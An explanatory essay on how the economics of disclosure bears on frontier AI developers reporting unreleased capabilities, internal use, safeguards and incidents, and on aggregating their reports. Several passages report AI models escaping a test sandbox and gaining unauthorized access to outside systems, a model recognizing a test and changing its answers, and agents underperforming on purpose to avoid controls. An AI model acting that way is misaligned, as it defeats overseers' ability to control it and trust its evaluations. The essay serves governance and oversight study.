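# Turning AI developers' private safety information into public signals about capabilities

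## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Each sells access to some of its models and keeps others for its own use. Outsiders can test the models on sale, but they depend on what the developer chooses to publish or must report by law to learn how strong its newest unreleased model is, what the company uses it for, and what went wrong when staff tested it. This knowledge is the developer's private information. A public signal is a published number, rating or finding that outsiders can use to update their beliefs about AI capabilities or risks. It is an open problem whether anyone can combine several companies' private information into credible public signals without forcing each company to reveal its secrets.

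The problem became more pressing in 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and that people inside were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models at all. Most of what the public knows about such systems and their risks has come from the companies, and the US administration has encouraged them to police their own safety (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

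### Four kinds of private information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts developers' private safety information into three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses four: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A different set of four is convenient for building public signals: the capabilities of unreleased models, their internal use, their safeguards (with test results), and incidents.

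In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called only Model 2 in a *Risk Report* (2026), one of a series assessing the dangers of its own systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plan to release the model, although it appeared stronger than Mythos, then Anthropic's top model. Four days later OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested a coming model named Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills in OpenAI's own safety framework. In both cases outsiders learned of the capability because the company decided to tell them. Developers also have reasons to keep such details private. Charnock and colleagues point out that the details can show competitors where a company is putting its resources, or alert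 them to a new training run well before release.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own research and operations, whether or not the model is also on sale. Benzinga's account of the same document, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), reports that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote a "large majority" of the code that the company merged into its production software. Outsiders care about internal deployment because a faulty or compromised model that helps to build its successor could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or spoil the successor's training data. California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, but Charnock and colleagues observe that it does not specify which facts about internal use to disclose. Companies hesitate to volunteer these facts because describing who does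 what can reveal a proprietary workflow, and admitting that models work for long stretches without supervision may attract regulators' attention.

Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access rules that are meant to keep a model from doing harm. For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. This surfaced in the August document, and The Next Web reported it in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No customer testing the public product could have found this out. There is also a reasonable case for keeping safeguards secret, because a precise description of a monitor is useful to anyone trying to get past it, including a misaligned model.

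Incidents are actual safety failures. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and announced on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The review had missed a further set of transcripts. When Anthropic staff came across them in August, they found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed by the company for about seven months. The well-known public databases of AI incidents would not have helped, because they collect tangible harms from deployed systems and leave out near misses, as Kolt and colleagues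 noted in 2024.

Most of these examples come from Anthropic because it published them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that reading the company's list of mistakes moderately improved his opinion of it, assuming it had not left out the worst ones. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a shorter list has made fewer mistakes or disclosed fewer.

### Deployment lag

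A capability usually exists inside a company for some time, known as the deployment lag, before outsiders can observe it. Companies spend part of this time on safety work. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, and in 2026 it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Companies also have commercial reasons to delay release. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected them to keep their strongest model private and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it, partly because selling the original would let competitors train their own imitations. The lag is not new. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI already had another model that had reached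 gold-medal level at the leading mathematics olympiad and that it would not release for months, according to Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier*.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It learned of three unreleased models whose training ended in July 2026 (Model 2), in August to September (Model 3) and in September to October (Model 4), according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, a variant of Model 3, according to Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Outsiders could therefore first run a benchmark (a standard test) on Mythos 5.2 about two or three months after Model 3's training ended, and by then Model 4 was already finished. They may also be testing a weaker version, since the early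 Model 3 that METR received was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released.

If capabilities rise by *r* points a month and public scores lag internal ones by *L* months, the best public score is about *r* × *L* points below the best internal one. If the pace doubles and the lag stays the same, this gap also doubles, and a three-month lag then hides as much progress as used to take six months. The acceleration also appears late in public scores, which stay on the old trend for the first *L* months after the pace changes.

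Anthropic's technical documentation for Haiku 5.5, a released model, estimated that progress had recently sped up to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained that METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argued that data from public models alone still left room for the view that progress had jumped once and then continued at its usual rate, but that the internal data points ruled this out. That may be too strong, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number.

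Accounts also differ on the size of the gap. Mills's sources said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, but Mowshowitz judged Anthropic's newest internal model to be reasonably close to its newest release. The sources may have meant different models, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

The lag can also be indefinite, because a developer may never release a model. Anthropic did not intend to release Model 2. Of the 20 researchers who clearly answered the question in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, while a fifth expected public release. The group is small, but if they are right, outsiders will no longer be able to find out what exists by waiting for product launches. Publishing findings can shorten the lag even without a release. METR's findings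 about Model 4 appeared on November 5, within weeks of the end of its training. Reports have delays too, and Anthropic's August document described the state of affairs on July 15.

### From company reports to a public signal

METR studied one company. Aggregation combines several developers' reports into one figure or finding, which need not identify any developer. Every method requires each company to report something, someone to combine the reports, and someone to publish the result.

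A developer may say nothing about a model or an accident, misreport by stating something untrue, or report selectively by publishing only the true results that suit it. Selective reporting is harder to object to. One partial defence against false figures is to ask for several that constrain one another. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) proposed that companies disclose the expected length of a training run, the computing power, the size of the dataset and the capability they expect to result. Under scaling laws, the empirical regularities that connect these quantities, the figures should roughly fit together, and a set that does not fit is a reason to ask questions. This check would catch a careless lie, but it would miss a developer that misstated all four figures in proportion or one that was honestly mistaken about its own activities,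 as Anthropic was about its incident count in July.

Combining companies' reports loses detail. If three companies report that AI has sped up their research by factors of 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, the average is 1.83. The average is the same if they report 1.8, 1.8 and 1.9. A regulator worried about the fastest company couldn't distinguish these cases from the average alone. The reports may also use different scales. Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, and a score from another company's in-house index would need converting before anyone could combine the two.

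Publishing can expose an individual firm. In the first of those examples, if the company that reported 1.3 also made its figure public, the company that reported 1.2 could multiply the average by three, subtract the two figures it knows, and work out the third company's 3.0. This is a realistic worry because there are so few frontier developers, and the usual response is to publish less. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality.

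That protects the company but loses more detail, and METR's work at Anthropic indicates how much can be lost. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers got METR's conclusions and a description of what was missing, but they had to trust that the redacted evidence supported the conclusions.

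### Who reads the signal

Governments want enough warning of dangerous capabilities to prepare for them, and they want to know whether anyone is training a frontier model in their territory without their knowledge. Rivals would use the same signal to infer release dates, costs and research strategy, and might speed up in response. Investors look for evidence that a developer is ahead of its competitors. Members of the public, whether or not they use the product, mainly want to know whether it is safe and how it will affect their lives.

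A developer has reason to look strong to some of these readers and harmless to others. For example, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That pace suggests to investors that Anthropic has a technical lead, and to regulators that it is approaching its own danger thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR did conclude that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. In private, a company can emphasize different things to each audience. A public signal reaches all of them at once, so the company has to settle on one figure, and whether it would prefer a higher or lower one depends on whose reaction it cares about most at the time.

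Competition also complicates developers' motives for withholding information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that it might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. Both may well be true, but a company that cared only about commercial sensitivity would have every reason to cite the risks as well, and an outsider cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

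Some designs therefore send different information to different readers. Kolt and colleagues would give governments the details of development, but share information about risks and safeguards with other developers only if those developers contribute their own. According to Belfield, privately sharing sensitive commercial information with selected competitors may raise competition law concerns, while sharing it with the public or a government should not.

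### Honest reports and usable summaries

A public summary of the companies' reports can mislead because the reports are dishonest or because of how they are summarised. The average of the three speed-ups, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0, would mislead even if all three companies told the truth, and even a perfect formula for combining reports would not correct false ones.

In the public version of its August document, Anthropic stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private text and suggested that "roughly two" would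 have told readers more. The public sentence agreed with the company's best estimate, so it is hard to call false, but it left out the uncertainty, and readers could not tell how close the company thought it was to a factor of two.

Audits and penalties address honesty, while published ranges and common definitions help with the summary. These remedies can also conflict. Pooling reports so that readers can't tell which company sent which figure gives a nervous developer less to fear from telling the truth, but it also makes a false figure harder to trace.

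## Economic models of when a company discloses truthfully

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a seller will tell less-informed buyers. The answer depends largely on whether the buyers can check the claim. In verifiable disclosure, the seller can withhold a fact but cannot fake it. In cheap talk, the seller can say anything without penalty, and buyers cannot check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of the theory into these two cases and studies the cases in between, where a sender can lie but incurs a penalty for it. AI developers make both kinds of statement. A score on a public benchmark for a released model is close to verifiable disclosure, because anyone can rerun the test. An estimate of how much AI has sped up the company's own research is close to cheap talk, unless an outsider such as METR sees the data.

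### Unraveling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, can print it on the box for free and cannot lie. If a box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty, since a seller with three apples would have printed "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should assume a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year.

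For example, suppose many firms sell products whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and every firm wants the highest price it can get.

1. Suppose no firm discloses. Buyers expect the average quality, 0.5, and pay that. A firm with quality 0.8 can prove it and collect 0.8 instead, and every other firm above 0.5 gains in the same way.
2. Only firms below 0.5 are now silent. Their average quality is 0.25, so buyers pay a silent firm 0.25, and the firms between 0.25 and 0.5 start to disclose.
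3. The price for silence drops to 0.125, more firms disclose, and so on.

More generally, if all firms below a threshold *t* stay silent, buyers pay *t*/2 for a silent firm's product. A firm just below the threshold could get almost *t* by disclosing, so it discloses, and the threshold falls until it reaches zero. Economists call this unraveling. Buyers read silence as bad news, so nearly every firm discloses. In such a market the government needs a law against lying but not a law requiring disclosure.

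Unraveling occurs only if the firm can prove its information cheaply and reliably, buyers know that the firm has the information, and the firm wants every reader to think as highly of it as possible. Readers must also infer bad news from silence, which subjects in laboratory experiments often fail to do.

An AI developer can prove that a model is able to do something by letting an outsider watch, but it has no equivalent way to prove that a model is unable to do something, because a low score may only mean that the model or its testers did not try very hard. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) models this asymmetry with an agent that can score below its true capability but not above it. The agent performs as well as it can when the score has no consequences, and performs worse the more likely the score is to influence later controls. This result is about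 agents that underperform on purpose, but a developer has a similar incentive when deciding how thoroughly to test its own model.

Even a developer that wants to prove a model harmless may not be able to trust its own evidence. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an early example in which Claude 3.7 planned to submit wrong answers, recognized that it was probably taking a test, and then submitted the right ones. Claims about risk are even harder to check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on the best methods for modeling AI risk. Nuclear engineers can specify how a reactor might fail and assign probabilities to the failures, but nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI system. A developer's claim that its model is low-risk is therefore too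 vague for anyone to verify, like the claim of a doctor in Grossman's paper to be the world's best at treating ulcers.

Full disclosure is not always desirable, either. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an attacker does not know whether a defender is strong or weak, and an AI assistant can prove the defender's strength. The assistant does so whenever the defender is strong, so the attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds to it with a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than it would without the assistant. Developers face a similar problem with security. If the ones with good protection against theft prove it, thieves know to target the others.

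### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. If disclosing costs *c*, a firm whose value is at the threshold *t* gets *t* − *c* by disclosing and *t*/2 by staying silent. These must be equal, so *t* = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.2, the lowest 40% of firms stay silent, and buyers pay each of them 0.2. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no firm discloses. Buyers can no longer assume the worst about a silent firm, because some silent firms are only a little below average.

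*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) identifies two such costs for AI work: published material might help people misuse AI or give away trade secrets. The paper proposes four levels of disclosure. A researcher can publish everything, publish a redacted version, share the material confidentially with vetted outsiders, or register now that a restricted result exists and release it later. In Verrecchia's terms, the less public options reduce *c*. If confidential sharing cut the cost from 0.2 to 0.05, the share of firms that stay silent would fall from 40% to 10%, although fewer people would see each disclosure.

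Firms face different disclosure costs, and outsiders do not know what they are. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models these private, varying costs and fits the model to managers' earnings forecasts. The forecasts contained a substantial amount of bad news, which the classical models would rule out. A firm with low costs may publish a mediocre result while a better firm with higher costs stays silent. A longer list of published incidents from an AI developer may therefore reflect only lower reporting costs.

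Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full disclosure remains possible despite a cost if every firm is worth at least as much as its own disclosure would cost. This exception is often overlooked, and it does not apply to the example above, because some firms there have a quality below 0.2. The cost can even be negative, for instance when a firm benefits from coordinating with its competitors. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when rivals' internal capabilities are hidden, which gives AI developers one such reason to disclose.

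### When outsiders do not know whether a result exists

In 1985 Ronald Dye considered firms that might have nothing to disclose. A firm without a test result cannot prove it has none, so a firm with a bad result can pretend not to have one.

Suppose half of all firms have a result. The silent firms then include all firms without a result, whose average quality is 0.5, and all firms with a result below *t*, whose average quality is *t*/2. Weighting the two groups by size gives the price buyers pay a silent firm, (1 + *t*²) / (2 + 2*t*). At the threshold this price equals *t*, so *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and *t* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Firms with results below 0.41 stay silent, even though disclosure is free.

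If a share *u* of firms has no result, the threshold is √*u* / (1 + √*u*). It falls slowly as *u* shrinks. When one firm in ten lacks a result, the lowest 24% of informed firms can still hide, and when one in a hundred lacks a result, the lowest 9% can. The two obstacles reinforce each other. Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation for combining them, which implies that if half of firms have a result and disclosure costs 0.2, informed firms below about 0.63 stay silent.

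Outsiders usually do not know which tests an AI developer has run, or even which models it has. Developers are also unaware of their own problems often enough that one hiding a problem can plausibly claim ignorance. Anthropic went about seven months without noticing one of its own incidents, so a developer that reports no incidents may have looked and found none, or may not have looked. Requiring every developer to run the same tests on the same dates would remove much of the ambiguity. Registering each test before running it would also help, because outsiders could then ask about any missing result.

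Registration also guards against selective reporting. Suppose a developer privately tests 20 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the best score. If the scores differ only by luck and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score is 0.5, but the best of the 20 will average about 0.95. Even a reader who verifies the published score could therefore greatly overestimate the model.

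### Statements that nobody can check

Suppose a model's danger, *m*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its developer knows *m* and wants precautions of strength *m*. The regulator wants slightly more, *m* + 0.1, and sets the precautions after hearing the developer's report. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer whose model had a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4, and the regulator would add 0.1 and set the precautions at the 0.5 the developer wanted. The regulator can work this out, so it does not believe exact figures.

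Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender in such a situation reports, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. A formula in Dean's (2017) lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, gives two intervals for this example, with the boundary at 0.7. When the developer reports "low", the regulator assumes the middle of the range from 0 to 0.7, which is 0.35, and sets precautions at 0.45. When the developer reports "high", the regulator sets them at 0.95. A developer at exactly 0.7 finds both levels of precaution equally far from what it wants, and all others prefer to report the true category. Because the developer is tempted to understate the danger, the "low" category is wider, and a "low" report can therefore carry less information.

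If the conflict of interest is *a*, the developer's reports can distinguish *p* categories only if 2*ap*(*p* − 1) is less than 1. That allows up to seven categories when *a* is 0.01, three when it is 0.05 and two when it is 0.1. The regulator learns nothing when *a* is 0.25 or more. It may also learn nothing when interests are close, because a developer that expects to be ignored has no reason to report anything meaningful, and the regulator then has no reason to listen.

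A scheme that depends on statements from AI developers that can't be checked should therefore ask for a few broad levels. If a developer has reason to shade the figure, a reported speed-up of "1.83" may be no more informative than "between 1.5 and 2.5". *Noisy talk* finds that, with similar preferences, a small amount of random error in the messages can improve welfare at almost every level of conflict.

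Coarse categories can also appear when evidence is checkable but the seller chooses the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve buyers' information by raising the standard. This is a reason not to let each developer design the threshold it reports against.

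Some statements are so easy to make that they hardly distinguish one company from another. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argued that a developer's pledge to behave ethically cannot by itself signal ethical intent, because a signal must reliably correlate with the behavior it stands for. Investors can also learn little about a particular company from an AI risk warning in its annual report, because most S&P 500 companies now include one. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the share that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

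### Investors and regulators as readers of the same report

Farrell and Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that one audience can make a speaker either more or less truthful with the other. Suppose a developer's unreleased model is either strong or weak. If investors believe it is strong, the developer gains 3 if they are right, because it can put the extra money to good use, and 1 if they are wrong. If regulators believe it is strong, the developer loses 2 in either case because they impose stricter rules.

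In private, the developer would tell investors it is strong and regulators it is weak whatever the truth, so neither would believe it. In public, it has to tell both the same thing. Claiming to be strong nets it 3 − 2 = 1 if the claim is true and 1 − 2 = −1 if it is false. The developer therefore tells the truth, because addressing both audiences at once removes its incentive to lie to either.

The comparison changes when the sender can prove its statements. *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that full disclosure may then happen in private but not in public, and never the reverse. For example, this happens if the two gains are swapped, so that investors' confidence is worth 1 to a strong developer and 3 to a weak one. In private, a strong developer proves its strength to investors and a weak one proves its weakness to regulators, so both audiences learn the truth. In public, both developers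 stay silent, because a strong one would lose more from regulators than it gained from investors, and a weak one would give up the chance that investors took it for strong.

This suggests that public statements may be better for forecasts and other claims that nobody can check, while confidential reports may be better for results that come with evidence. The suggestion is tentative because outsiders do not know how much each audience's opinion matters to a developer.

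### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A firm can also choose whether to learn its own quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly as before, but a firm learns its own only if it pays for a test. If the law requires it to publish the result, it will receive 0.5 on average, the same as for an untested product. Testing would not raise its expected revenue, so the firm does not pay for the test.

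If disclosure is voluntary, the firm can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. While buyers pay 0.5 when a firm stays silent, a firm that tests has an even chance of a result above 0.5, worth 0.75 on average, and otherwise stays silent and collects 0.5. It earns 0.625 on average, so it would pay up to 0.125 for the test. As more firms test, buyers lower the price they pay silent firms, and testing becomes more attractive. If the test is free, every firm tests, and unraveling leads them to disclose their results. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) points out the paradox that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

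Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, favored mandatory disclosure for sellers. In his model, voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to acquire information, some of which helps them get a better price without making the product more valuable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues that this result depends on sellers and buyers starting out equally informed. If sellers know something before they investigate, voluntary disclosure can be the better rule. AI developers do know something beforehand, since they have watched the model throughout its training.

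Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have, but gives them less reason to collect it. The choice does not matter under strict liability, where the firm pays for all the harm it causes, because consumers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk. This result is little help with catastrophic AI risks, because no company could pay for all the harm. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) explains that a cap on liability prevents the regulator from making a firm bear all the damage, which limits how far the regulator can push the firm to investigate.

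AI developers will test for most capabilities even if they must disclose the results, because they need those results to build and sell their models. Mandatory disclosure is more likely to discourage tests that can produce little except bad news, such as a search through old transcripts for incidents. Polinsky and Shavell note that mandatory disclosure would be clearly better if the government could regulate testing perfectly, but real testing requirements have gaps. US rules, for example, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A list of required AI tests would have similar gaps, and new capabilities would make it out of date much sooner.

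An audience can sometimes learn more when it can't see whether a company has run tests. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), a sender would like to commit to knowing nothing. But if testing costs little and nobody can see whether the sender has tested, it tests anyway, and its audience ends up better informed. Registering tests in advance makes them visible, which could let a developer commit to ignorance. Registration is therefore safer when the law or the rules of a reporting scheme also require the tests.

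### Audits and penalties

An auditor can check some reports that ordinary readers cannot. Let *G* be what a company gains by lying, *p* the probability that the auditor detects the lie and *F* the penalty. The company does better by reporting honestly if *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. For a lie worth $50 million and a 10% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed $500 million, far above the fines in current US state laws on frontier AI. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a variant in which a company caught lying also loses its gain, which would lower the required penalty to $450 million.

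Raising the chance of detection is often more practical than raising the penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an illustrative example under India's data protection law. Complying costs a company 100 million rupees a year, while a breach that the regulator penalizes costs it 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. The company should comply if the probability that a breach occurs and is detected is above about 2.9%. A penalty of this size is large enough, so compliance depends mostly on whether the regulator has the staff to detect violations.

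The condition is harder to meet for frontier AI developers. An honest report could delay a major release or lower the price of a share offering, so the gain from lying may run to billions of dollars. The auditor also needs access to internal systems to detect a lie. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI companies might manipulate the information they share, much as financial firms game stress tests, and identifies when to inspect them as an open question for economists.

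*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who chooses a separate audit probability for each possible report and can adjust these probabilities after seeing how all the reports are distributed. An auditor of AI developers could check reassuring reports more often than worrying ones, and check more of the reassuring reports if every company suddenly started sending them.

If nobody can impose fines, the organizer of a reporting scheme can threaten to exclude companies that lie. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) studies this threat over repeated rounds. If taking part in future rounds is worth *V* times the most a participant can gain from one lie, auditing with probability 1/*V* is enough to deter lying. For example, if future participation is worth twenty times that gain, a 5% chance of an audit is enough. The threat does not work on a company that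 expects little from future rounds, perhaps because it is dropping out of the AI race or expects to win it soon.

Penalties also tend to leave small distortions in place. In *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a company declares how people use its AI system, and auditors test the system on that mix of uses. The regulator compares the declaration with actual traffic and charges the company for the discrepancy. The gain from slightly misstating the mix is proportional to the size of the distortion, but the penalty grows with its square, so the company always comes out ahead with a small enough distortion. Larger penalties limit how much failure the company can hide, but in the general case, halving that limit requires a penalty four times as large.

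### Safe harbours

Penalties for withholding information can make a company disclose less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller that owes its buyers damages if it is caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages or the chance of detection makes the seller disclose less often. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes one explanation: the damages act as insurance. Buyers who expect compensation will pay a silent seller more, which makes silence more attractive. The paper also describes a later model that adds reputational harm, in which sellers with very bad news disclose it and those with moderately bad news stay silent. The insurance effect should be weaker for AI reporting laws, because the fines go to the state and not to the customers or investors whom the company misled.

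Fines can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, an effect that applies more directly to AI. Suppose a company may have had an incident without noticing, and outsiders would have a 20% chance of discovering it. If the company does not look, it expects to pay 20% of the fine for any such incident. If it looks, finds the incident and reports it, it pays the whole fine. The company is therefore better off not looking, even if the search is free. Anthropic's 2026 review of its test transcripts was a search of this kind, and a heavy fine for each incident would have been a reason not to start it.

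A safe harbour rule reduces or removes the penalty for failures that a company finds and reports itself. In this example, if searching is free, it benefits the company once the reduced fine is below 20% of the full one. If searching costs money, the reduced fine must be lower still, because the company pays for the search even when it finds nothing. Full immunity would encourage searching the most, but it would also give companies less reason to prevent incidents. Where searching is cheap, a reduced fine just below 20% avoids this problem, because a company that has an incident still expects to pay almost as much as before. The protection should cover the incident but not a false report about it, or companies could use the safe harbour to misreport.

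### A checklist of conditions

A company is more likely to disclose truthfully the more of these conditions hold.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Readers or auditors can check the report | Mostly for what released models can do; rarely for safety, missing capabilities or internal use |
| Disclosure costs the company little | Seldom in public; more often under confidentiality |
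| Outsiders know which models and test results exist | No, unless developers must register them |
| The company has reason to run the test | Yes for capabilities that sell; less so for incidents and dangerous capabilities |
| The company wants to make the same impression on every reader | No, since investors and regulators react differently to strength |
| Uncheckable claims use a few broad levels | Sometimes; developers define many of the levels themselves |
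| Detection probability times penalty exceeds the gain from lying | Doubtful where a release or share sale is at stake |
| Reporting a failure costs less than waiting for others to find it | Depends on the law and on how likely discovery is |
| Readers treat silence as bad news | Only in part |

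## Combining reports from a handful of companies

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that governments develop systems for AI developers to report confidentially on how automated their own research is, perhaps with only industry-wide aggregates published. Because there are so few frontier developers, the choice of aggregate matters a great deal. If AI does 20, 30, 40 and 80% of research tasks at four fictional developers, the mean is 42.5%, the median is 35% and the maximum is 80%.

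### Mean, median and maximum

A government that wants early warning of automated research cares most about D. The maximum is the only one of these statistics that shows D's figure, but it is also the one D can most easily falsify.

| Reports from A, B, C and D | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 80 (all true) | 42.5 | 35 | 80 |
| 20, 30, 40, 40 (D understates) | 32.5 | 35 | 40 |
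| 90, 30, 40, 80 (A overstates) | 60 | 60 | 90 |

If D reports 40% when its true share is 80%, the maximum halves, the mean falls by 10 points and the median does not change. The median also would not have changed if D had really doubled its share from 40% to 80% over a year, because it does not depend on the leader's exact figure. Any statistic that changes with real progress at one company also changes with a false report from that company, so a cleverer formula cannot solve the problem.

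With four companies, one false report can move the median a lot. If A claims 90% to impress investors, the median jumps from 35% to 60%, which is more than the mean changes. In a large sample, one false report can only push the median to a neighboring value, which is usually close. Here the neighboring value is 40 points away. A trimmed mean, which the administrators of the LIBOR interest rate used, drops the highest and lowest reports before averaging, but with four companies that is the same as the median.

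One compromise is to publish how many companies have passed a threshold. "One of four developers is above 50%" shows that one company is well ahead, and D would have to understate its figure by at least 30 points to change the count. The count is easier to manipulate when a company is near the threshold, since a company at 52% could change it by understating its figure by 2 points.

The mean also gives every percentage point equal weight. Chan and colleagues point out that one task that still needs a human, such as setting the direction of research, can hold back an otherwise automated process. Automating that last task could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the figures. If D went from 95 to 100%, the mean would rise by only 1.25 points.

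### Errors that companies share

Honest companies also make mistakes. Suppose each company's figure has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two companies have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of *n* reports is *n*σ² for the individual errors plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ² for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the mean:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the standard error for four companies is 0.5σ. If ρ is 0.5, the standard error is 0.79σ. With a σ of 10 points, the 95% range around the mean of 42.5 widens from about 33–52 to about 27–58.

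Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources provide as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, these four companies are equivalent to 1.6 independent companies, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only two. Adding companies therefore helps less than making their errors less alike. Cutting the correlation to 0.2, perhaps by having different outsiders check each company with different methods, would reduce the standard error for four companies to 0.63σ, while an unlimited number of companies with a correlation of 0.5 could not get it below 0.71σ.

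AI developers have several reasons to err in the same direction. Their researchers use similar tools and may share an enthusiasm for them, and if a new law applied to any company above 50%, all of them would want to report less. Shared errors partly cancel when companies are compared. The standard error of the difference between two companies is 1.41σ if their errors are independent and σ if the correlation is 0.5. A constant bias also cancels out of the change from one quarter to the next, so an index of this kind may be better at showing acceleration than the level of automation.

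All of this assumes that the companies measure the same thing. If C counts tasks and D counts hours, the average of their figures has no clear meaning. Chan and colleagues warn that pooling such figures without standard methods could be misleading, especially if the figures come from surveys in which staff judge their own productivity.

### What rivals can work out by subtraction

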